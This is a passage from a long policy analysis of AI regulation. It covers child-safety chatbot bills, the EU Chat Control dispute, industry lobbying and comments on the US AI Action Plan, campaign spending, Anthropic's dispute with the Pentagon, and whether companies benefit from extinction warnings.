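Other states are following, though not always with the same purpose. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns against "moral panic". Ambrose argues that legislators turn to child protection whenever a technology is new, then copy age checks and bans that worked badly for social media. The report instead favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes money from technology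 companies, but courts have given the warning some support by striking down state online-safety laws on free-speech grounds. Some attorneys general are using existing statutes instead of waiting for new ones. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

### Why Congress has not followed

Congress has acted on one AI harm with identifiable young victims. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the bill, and only two House members voted against it.

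Bills to protect children from chatbots, by contrast, have not passed Congress. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would bar AI companions for minors. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that bereaved parents wrote to the chairs of two Senate committees before the bill's April 2026 committee session. Days earlier, Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz had introduced a bill requiring "family accounts" that parents control. Two more bills with sponsors from both parties followed in June and July. In November, CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* reported that Congress had still passed none of these bills, and that critics blamed technology companies' donations.

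Money may be part of the reason, but the bills also propose different remedies. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, the senators accept the frame but contest the action. No senator argues against protecting children, but one wants to bar them from using the product and another wants to give their parents controls over it. A senator who has sponsored one bill also has a defensible reason not to vote for another.

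### An extinction campaign about childhood

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign, more than it had spent on marketing and communications in all of 2025. The institute had organised the 2023 pause letter and an October 2025 petition to prohibit superintelligence. Combs reports in *Protect what's human* that one advertisement asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and adds that machines cannot raise children. Another praises the hands that built America. None of the lines Combs quotes mentions extinction or superintelligence. Garcia endorsed the campaign.

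The institute's choice fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about children scored near the top and messages about extinction scored at the bottom, though the institute may have had other reasons. The advertisements asked viewers to support regulating AI in general, so a legislator who backed a chatbot law could fairly claim to have met that request.

People who worry about extinction disagree about whether concern for children helps their cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an old fear that everyday concerns would push extinction out of legislation, but argues that they may instead help get it included, because job losses and chatbots make people angry enough to organise, and a large coalition can later ask for more.

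The failed Senate deal of 2025 is a partial test that supports the pessimists. News From The States reported that the compromise made room for laws on child safety and deepfakes but barred laws regulating AI models and decision-making systems. Blackburn would have had much less reason to withdraw if the exemption for children had no loopholes. If the deal had passed, states would have had to choose between the federal money and laws like SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law that California passed that September. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the vote but complained that Blackburn was, as always, "focusing on the wrong threats".

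Companies can also separate the two subjects. According to Tech Policy Press, Google has proposed a special regulator for the most advanced models while leaving more familiar harms largely to existing law. A government could adopt either part of the proposal without the other.

The child-safety laws themselves would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A reminder every three hours does not affect whether a model can help make a weapon or evade its developer's control. California's audit comes closest, since it gives outsiders a reason to examine a company's risk assessments and will create work for firms that know how to do so. However, those auditors will be looking for harm to children. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires different expertise, and a later law would have to extend the audit to cover it.

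### What the Pope has asked for

Religious leaders connect child protection and AI more readily than legislators do. Pope Leo XIV told a conference on children and AI in November 2025 that governments have a responsibility to protect the dignity of minors, including by updating data-protection laws. He did not ask for a ban, and he insisted that policies are not enough without daily education by trained adults (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with participants in the Conference “The Dignity of Children and Adolescents”*, 2025). The child-protection groups Fondazione Child and the Child Dignity Alliance have promoted a declaration, *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the arrival of AI "a moral moment".

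Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, to AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on workers' rights that later inspired Catholic trade unions and political parties. The new letter discusses the effect of synthetic content on children, but The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* found officials paying most attention to its warning about concentrated power. In September, after Trump had called fears of AI escaping control a hoax, Leo told reporters that these fears were not "fake news", though he wasn't panicking, according to 24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова опасенията за изкуствения интелект да се приемат сериозно*.

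No AI law can yet be traced to the Pope. Newsom had signed California's first chatbot law, and New York's had taken effect, before the Pope's November address. Leo did receive Garcia in an audience, which raised the bereaved mother's standing, and any effect on law may take time, as *Rerum Novarum* took decades to shape labour law. American religious conservatives also have their own complaints about AI. One mother told the Senate hearing in September 2025 that chatbots had turned her son against the family's church.

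### Borrowing the children

Few people will oppose protecting children, so framing a bill that way is useful to anyone trying to pass it. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes near-identical chatbot bills whose duties towards minors apply only under narrow conditions. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, so the duties would not apply to a company that only suspected it. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using chatbots, testified against a child-safety bill. An advocate who testified with her wrote in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* that the bill was "worse than doing nothing".

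In Europe the dispute concerns a law that would have required more use of AI. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and grooming. Software can find known images by matching them against a database, but finding new images or grooming requires AI to classify the content. Thorn, an American non-profit co-founded by the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore, sells detection software and stood to gain customers.

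According to the Social Cyber Institute's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis*, a set of case studies prepared with generative AI, *Fortune* reported that Thorn had registered as a charity in the EU's lobbying database and spent more than $630,000 on lobbying in a single year. It also cites emails reported by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, in which the responsible commissioner, Ylva Johansson, thanked Thorn for helping with the proposal. EDRi called this regulatory capture.

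The charge against Thorn is serious but doesn't explain the whole proposal. Child-protection groups such as ECPAT and Eurochild, which had no software to sell, also campaigned for it. Thorn also knows more about detection tools than most officials because it builds them. But its expert advice also served its commercial interest, and its charitable purpose made legislators less likely to ask about that interest.

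Concern for children did not win the argument this time, because opponents could publicly argue that scanning everybody's messages violates privacy and wouldn't work well. More than 600 experts made the same argument in an open letter in December 2026, reported in TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They wrote that nobody can currently build a detector of new abuse material or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. Even at one per cent, a program would wrongly flag ten million of every billion innocent messages. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, replies that such objections rest on misconceptions, and that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of abuse.

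Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that Denmark, which was chairing the governments' talks, proposed dropping compulsory scanning in October 2025. In March 2026 Parliament rejected, by 307 votes to 306, an extension of the temporary rule that let companies scan voluntarily, and the rule lapsed in April. In July members voted 311 to 228 against reviving it, but rejecting it at that stage required a majority of all members, not just of those voting, so the rule was revived and now runs until April 2028. By late November negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had yet to agree whether companies may search other messages for new abuse material and grooming, and whether a judge must approve the search first.

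## How do companies that control AI shape what governments hear and do?

A company can influence a government without contacting it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in market democracies, because companies decide how much to invest and voters blame politicians when jobs disappear. A minister considering a strict AI law will ask whether the next data centre will go elsewhere, even if no company has threatened to move it. Political scientists call this structural power. It is hard to observe because it often works by keeping bills from being introduced.

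Companies use instrumental power deliberately, for example by lobbying, donating money and hiring former officials. Their informational power comes from controlling access to the product. A regulator who wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually needs the developer's permission to test it. Medicines regulators also depend on companies for data, but they can keep a drug off the market until the data arrive, which most governments can't do with AI.

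Data & Society (2026), an American research institute, describes the US government's unusually close structural dependence on AI companies. The Trump administration is reducing the risks of building data centres and power plants, opening foreign markets to American AI infrastructure, and acquiring stakes in key firms, including about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A government that owns shares loses money when its rules hurt the company. But the companies also depend on the government for permits, export licences and contracts, and they can't move a data centre after building it. Their threat to invest elsewhere is therefore most credible before construction starts.

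### Quiet issues and loud ones

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests why business does not always win. It compares the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Organised managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters weren't paying attention. Politicians gain little from mastering a subject that voters ignore, so they defer to managers' expertise and leave decisions to working groups. Once voters care, politicians compete for their approval, and expertise counts for less.

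If Culpepper is right, a frame matters mainly by getting enough voters to care about an issue, and whether campaigners talk about extinction, rights or children would matter less. The theory fits the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws, since the ban drew little notice until its opponents publicised it. It also fits Europe, where companies have had more success in technical standards bodies, which few voters have heard of.

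An issue can be in the news every day without changing how people vote, as AI's low ranking among voters' concerns suggests. Companies can also campaign publicly, and a warning about losing to China may be as easy to publicise as one about chatbots.

### Fifteen ways to influence a rule

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined how companies influence American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions are required, so a good law that companies lobbied for is not capture.

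In January and February 2024, researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States. They did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews covered 15 mechanisms of influence, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Mechanisms | Interviews that raised them |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, including lobbying; deliberate procedural delay | Advocacy 13; delay 1 |
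| Incentives | Donations and gifts; private threats; the "revolving door" of staff between industry and government | Donations 4; threats none; experts disagreed about the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; control of information; flooding officials with information | Agenda-setting 15; control 9; flooding 1 |
| Culture | Shared identity; personal networks; status | Status 7; shared identity rarely |
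| Indirect influence | Academia; private auditors and standards bodies; public relations; the media | Academia 10 |

Interviewees most often answered that companies set the policy agenda, which they do largely through framing. They said that companies tell officials to avoid regulation so that America can win an arms race with China, and that companies present safety as being in conflict with innovation. One researcher thought that companies' focus on generated text and images lets surveillance and military uses go unnoticed. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which then become the obvious starting point for a law, as happened with California's SB 53.

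Advocacy, the second most common answer, is easier to count. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive when they lobby in private.

AI companies influence academic research partly through their computing power. Few universities can afford enough of it to study large models, so researchers collaborate with companies that can, and tend to choose questions the companies find useful. A company can also fund professors who already agree with it, which makes their view more prominent without changing anyone's opinion.

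Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These counts measure how many interviews raised a mechanism, not how much it changed a law. Interviewees also named 14 different public goals for regulation. Someone who puts innovation first may regard a light law as a success, while someone who puts safety first may see it as capture.

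### Ten thousand comments

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because what commenters asked for and the final plan are both public. The request for comments was not neutral. According to NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that published the replies, the White House wanted policies to sustain America's "AI dominance" and to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. The request drew 10,068 comments.

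In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. They gave nearly every remaining comment two labels from a list of six outlooks. The table shows who typically held each outlook and what the plan did about their requests, based on the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

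| Outlook | Typical senders | What they asked for | The published plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, venture capital firms | Few duties, and a federal law overriding state rules | Agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit some funding for states with burdensome ones |
| National security | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic | More AI in defence, and protection from rivals | Regular comparisons of military adoption with rivals, and intelligence on foreign AI projects |
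| Open AI | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | Freedom to publish models | Federal support for open models |
| Responsible AI | Microsoft, IBM, Intel | Voluntary standards based on the existing federal risk framework | The framework stays, without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Safety | Anthropic, Intel | Testing and security for powerful models | Research and government evaluations, with no duty on companies to test |
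| Public interest | Civil-rights and digital-rights groups | Bias audits, redress, and public notice before agencies use AI | No general requirement for any of these |

Companies disagreed about policy. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips and some models, while Meta opposed limits on exporting open models. Few companies of any kind took the public-interest position, and few besides Anthropic advocated for safety.

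The sorting has weaknesses that affect whose views seem to count. The "civil society" group includes trade associations, PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so it overstates how many comments came from outside business. The discarded comments included one declaring that AI had no place in America's future, a fairly clear moral position that did not count as constructive. Another 463 comments kept only one label, and their writers mostly expressed opposition, often calling AI's use of creative work theft. The two language models that Carvão and colleagues tested agreed on about 85% of the outlook labels, so many individual labels are uncertain.

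The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, read the same comments differently. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent about 93% of the comments, and that around 95% of the individuals' comments concerned copyright. Most were very short and hostile to AI. The plan made no recommendation on copyright. At its launch, Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learned from.

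The individuals who commented were not representative of the public, since artists had a strong reason to write and most people never heard of the request. Officials don't have to treat comments as votes either. But many AI developers opposed the individuals' most frequent request, and the plan did not grant it. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less room to individuals' worries about how AI would affect life.

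The match does not prove that companies' comments changed the plan. Trump's order of January 2025 had already made American dominance the goal before the government asked for comments. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Vice-President Vance told the Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. IAPP's *AI in every home* notes that the plan went beyond what commenters had suggested on faster permits for data centres and chip factories.

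Appointments are a more likely route of influence than comments, because officials who already hold an industry's view don't need its lobbyists to explain it. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, was a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had been an executive at the AI company Scale AI. Both signed the plan. Trump presented it at an event run by the Hill & Valley Forum and *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

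Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the Trump administration's AI Action Plan a handout to entrenched companies in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, but acknowledged that some experts' comments had reached the White House, including calls for AI evaluations. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, described the plan as more oversight without firm regulation in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. The plan funds research into why models behave as they do, and justifies it on national security grounds. Safety advocates thus got research that fitted the framing of AI as a race, but no new obligations on companies.

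Other kinds of governments also make little visible use of public comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) covers consultations in Australia, which drew 510 comments, Colombia, which drew 73, and the United States, which drew 326. The American consultation was the Biden administration's 2024 request for comments on open models, and individuals sent about three-quarters of the responses. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign in any of the three countries that officials responded to the comments. They add that the few people who answer such calls tend to be insiders who already have a voice.

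### Who is in the room

American states set up committees to study AI before legislating. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) scored the 18 reports that such committees had published. In each field, such as health, a report could earn up to two points for how fully it discussed AI's benefits and up to two for how fully it discussed the risks. Benefits scored higher overall. On government services, the reports earned 30 of 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. On agriculture, they mentioned no risks.

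Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the state reports with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from 65 research documents. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was mentioned in 48% of the research documents but in none of the state reports. Half of the state reports mentioned one rights concern, software that works worse for some groups than others, compared with 17% of the research documents.

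New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Migineishvili and colleagues noticed that the reports treat AI's spread as inevitable and almost never consider slowing or refusing it.

The evidence doesn't show that industry caused the committees' silence about runaway AI. The study did not compare committees with many company representatives to committees with few. The research catalogue also consists of documents chosen because they list risks, so it was bound to contain more risks than the committee reports. And a legislature can still act on a risk that a committee report leaves out. California's 2023 report is among the 18, and in 2025 the state passed a law that covers models evading their developers' control.

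Campaigners say taking part also depends on money. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, surveyed organisations about AI and found that only 17% tried to influence how companies and governments develop, use or regulate it, while about a third would have liked to. They lacked money, technical staff and access to information, and 45% said the organisations using AI did not disclose when and how they used it. A Nigerian respondent said that without local experts to audit a company's software, campaigners couldn't credibly challenge it.

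Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that funders are generous to people who want to build an AI safety institute or help a government write guardrails. When researchers suggest that the police or the welfare system may not need AI, "there is no money for that research". If Verma is right, criticism that would stop a sale gets less funding than other criticism. These accounts come from people who want more funding, and CIVICUS did not audit grants. But they agree with Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which experts said industry money rewards work the industry likes without buying opinions.

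### The race as a counter-frame

Companies with different business models and views on export controls shared an argument about competition with China. The Conference Board, an American business research group, found that technology firms commenting on the Action Plan often cast American leadership as a contest between a democratic order led by the United States and an authoritarian one led by China. The preamble to the published plan, *Winning the Race*, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*.

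People who frame AI as a race can counter all three frames for restraint by saying that a rival will not wait. They don't have to deny that AI could harm people, so their argument is hard to refute with evidence of harm. The race frame also suits politicians, who can present a company's request for fewer rules as patriotic. Industry did not invent it, and security officials have their own reasons to worry about China.

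US policy has not consistently followed the framing of AI as a race with China. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. Anthropic had urged the government to deny Chinese companies the best chips, which would be the obvious step if the contest with China came first. Nvidia had argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is also a race argument. Because the race framing can justify both selling the chips and withholding them, it doesn't explain the choice, and Nvidia's interests probably explain more of it.

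The frame and the companies' interests both favored limiting state laws. In their comments, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investors all asked for pre-emption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, and said that a patchwork of state laws would slow American developers. The Action Plan partly met this request by reviving the link between federal money and state AI rules. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized this move, which came weeks after the Senate had rejected the link. The plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, which left officials free to decide which laws qualified.

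House Republican leaders next tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December 2025 after opposition from both parties. Days later, Trump signed his order on state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, although *Blue States, Ignore Trump. Double Down on AI Regulation* (2025), a Politics at NYU opinion piece, says this one would block states from enforcing their AI regulations. The order set up a group of government lawyers to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Culpepper's theory would explain the change of method, because the order needed no votes in Congress, where senators had to vote on the record about an issue that had drawn wide public attention.

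The legal campaign has had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, because Colorado's governor had asked for revisions when he signed the original law in 2024, and companies had lobbied for them since. The governors of California and New York still signed their stricter chatbot laws that autumn, though the order's plan for a federal law left child safety, among other subjects, to the states.

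### Campaign money on both sides

In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It began with more than $100 million in commitments and sought one light federal AI standard in place of state AI laws. Meta prepared to spend $65 million through its own committees, mainly on state elections.

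Supporters of regulation organised too. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded a network called Public First. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group in February 2026, so some of the money supporting regulation came from a company that the regulation would cover.

Spending did not reliably decide the early contests. In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March, a committee in the Public First network spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. She beat Nida Allam, who had made the AI money a campaign issue, by about one percentage point. In Illinois the same month, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Foushee, as the incumbent, might have won without the money, and committees often choose candidates who are already likely to win.

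Leading the Future's advertising may reveal more than its results. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on catastrophic AI risks. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, and did not argue against the AI law. The committee would presumably have mentioned AI if it had expected voters to agree with it on the issue. Its approach avoided drawing voters' attention to AI, while any legislator considering a similar bill could see that they might be targeted too.

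### A company that refused

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, unusually, the company wanted limits and the government refused them. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree, and in February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

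Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far ruled differently on two designations. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that a parallel designation under another law could stand. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November.

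Norm entrepreneurs usually have to persuade the powerful from outside, but Anthropic also had something the military wanted and could refuse to supply it. Under the September ruling, however, the company's continuing influence over its model, which would let it enforce a limit, is a reason for the government to exclude it. If both rulings survive, a company may argue publicly for a norm without being punished for it, but it can't count on getting the Pentagon to buy on those terms.

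Anthropic's version of the norm was also narrower than that of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and offered to help improve them. More reliable models could therefore remove his objection. He objected in principle only to domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

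Anthropic lost government business by refusing, which is some evidence that it meant what it said, although Claude also rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps within days. Staff at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, accepting all lawful uses while saying its contract kept similar limits. The structural power Lindblom described belongs to an industry more than to any one company, and the government could look for another supplier.

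Defence officials objected that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. People who dislike corporate influence over AI law have some reason to agree, even if they welcome these limits, because another company could use the same leverage for worse ends. Congress could answer the objection by writing the limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

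## Does the extinction warning serve the companies that repeat it?

Critics on the left and the right say AI companies talk about extinction because it profits them. This charge combines three independent claims. The distraction claim is that such talk draws attention and regulation away from present harms. The incumbency claim is that companies want licences that would keep rivals out. The promotion claim is that calling a product dangerous advertises its power. Until 2026 most companies behaved in ways the incumbency claim doesn't predict, and nobody has properly measured distraction inside regulators, where it would matter most.

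### Changing the subject

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions, makes the fullest case that the extinction warning distracts from other harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953 tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer unfavourable findings by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about a technology that could wipe out civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and makes it seem that only the technology's makers can control it.

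The essay's evidence is mostly the order of events. Musk and others called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and none of the executives who signed the call observed the moratorium. In September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months after that, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

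The last step doesn't fit the dates. The Commission proposed weakening the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. In the months just after the speech, negotiators kept a rights assessment that the Commission had left out of its own draft. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies with most to gain from a change of subject, also didn't sign the moratorium letter.

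The contrast with tobacco is also too simple, because when lawmakers tried to act on a warning of catastrophe, part of the AI industry responded much as cigarette makers had. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for a high standard of evidence, which delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels, could also delay rules on AI. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made the same demands. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, dismissed the existential risk behind the bill as an illusion.

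A more careful version of the claim doesn't assume a conspiracy. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticise longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people could live in the future if humanity survives. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion then saves 100,000 lives on average. Almost any present concern looks small by comparison, and the calculation leaves out the right to equal treatment. Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities are personal judgements, not observed frequencies.

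This is a good objection to one argument for putting extinction first, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. People can also worry about extinction without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

Müller and Spielkamp also explain why companies might like talking about extinction. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Talk of extinction therefore threatens no current business, but a halt or a power to block a release would threaten sales immediately.

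Whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms depends on which people. Hoes and Gilardi tested voters in experiments and found no consistent sign that reading about extinction reduced their concern about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, goes further and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. It relies on a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms while concern about extinction grew. But ChatGPT was raising interest in every kind of AI risk that year, so attention to bias could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without the warnings.

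Distraction is harder to rule out for regulators than for voters. A voter can worry about two risks at once, but an agency with 20 technical staff has to decide how they spend their time. The most suggestive evidence for distraction is that Britain's AI institute dropped its work on bias in 2025 and kept its research on loss of control, though the government's turn towards national security explains that choice at least as well.

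Evidence from the United States points to distractions other than the extinction warning. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, at which the technology industry supplied more witnesses than any other group. Senators took up three of the industry's ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that it should carry American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said he didn't think the pause proposed by experts would happen. Leach argues that these ideas pushed present harms aside. However, the study looked for such themes and didn't count how much time senators spent on extinction or discrimination.

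The state committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues examined never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so concern about extinction can't have crowded anything out of them. The committees still treated bias only as a matter of assessing individual models, when it may come from the institution that uses them. A direct test of crowding out would compare the staff time and hearings an agency gave to present harms before and after it took up catastrophic risk, ideally alongside an agency that never did. Nobody seems to have done this.

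### A licence to keep rivals out

Conservatives have argued most forcefully that the extinction warning serves incumbent AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

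Sacks made his sharpest challenge on 13 September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for "pacing the frontier". In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to go ahead. He wrote that the two companies have a duopoly on the most advanced models, can slow down without permission, and should stop pretending antitrust law has to give way "so you can form a cartel".

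The commentator Erick Erickson argued in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so a large company can absorb the cost easily and a start-up may not be able to. Liability for damage, he argued, grows with what a product does, so it would fall hardest on the leading companies. Erickson noted that Amodei's essay asked Congress for transparency and outside auditing but didn't mention product liability. He cited as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

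If this account is right, we would expect companies that warn about extinction to ask for licences, support bills that impose heavy fixed duties, and resist liability. The best evidence for it is Altman's testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among supporters of the idea of a federal agency. Altman also asked that new laws not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale researchers. IBM's witness at the same hearing wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself.

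Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in a framework they published that September, but Congress never created one. By March 2025, leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to explaining how America could beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guesses that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The federal government now has a voluntary review instead of a licence, and Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

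A company that wanted to use licences against its rivals would be unlikely to have dropped its support for them under a president it was courting. The companies' positions on other measures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are protecting their market position.

| Company | California's SB 1047, 2024 | State AI laws since 2025 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for a federal override in 2025; endorsed four California bills in 2026 | Signed |
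| Google | Opposed | Asked for a federal override | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Asked for a federal override | Refused |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed SB 53 | Signed |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Sued Colorado over its law | Signed only the safety chapter |

SB 1047 is the most telling case, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so spared nearly every start-up, yet three of the richest developers opposed it. Anthropic fits the claim that incumbents benefit from regulation better than the others do, since it has supported rules more often and could meet them cheaply with its existing safety plans. But in 2024 it asked legislators to soften the bill.

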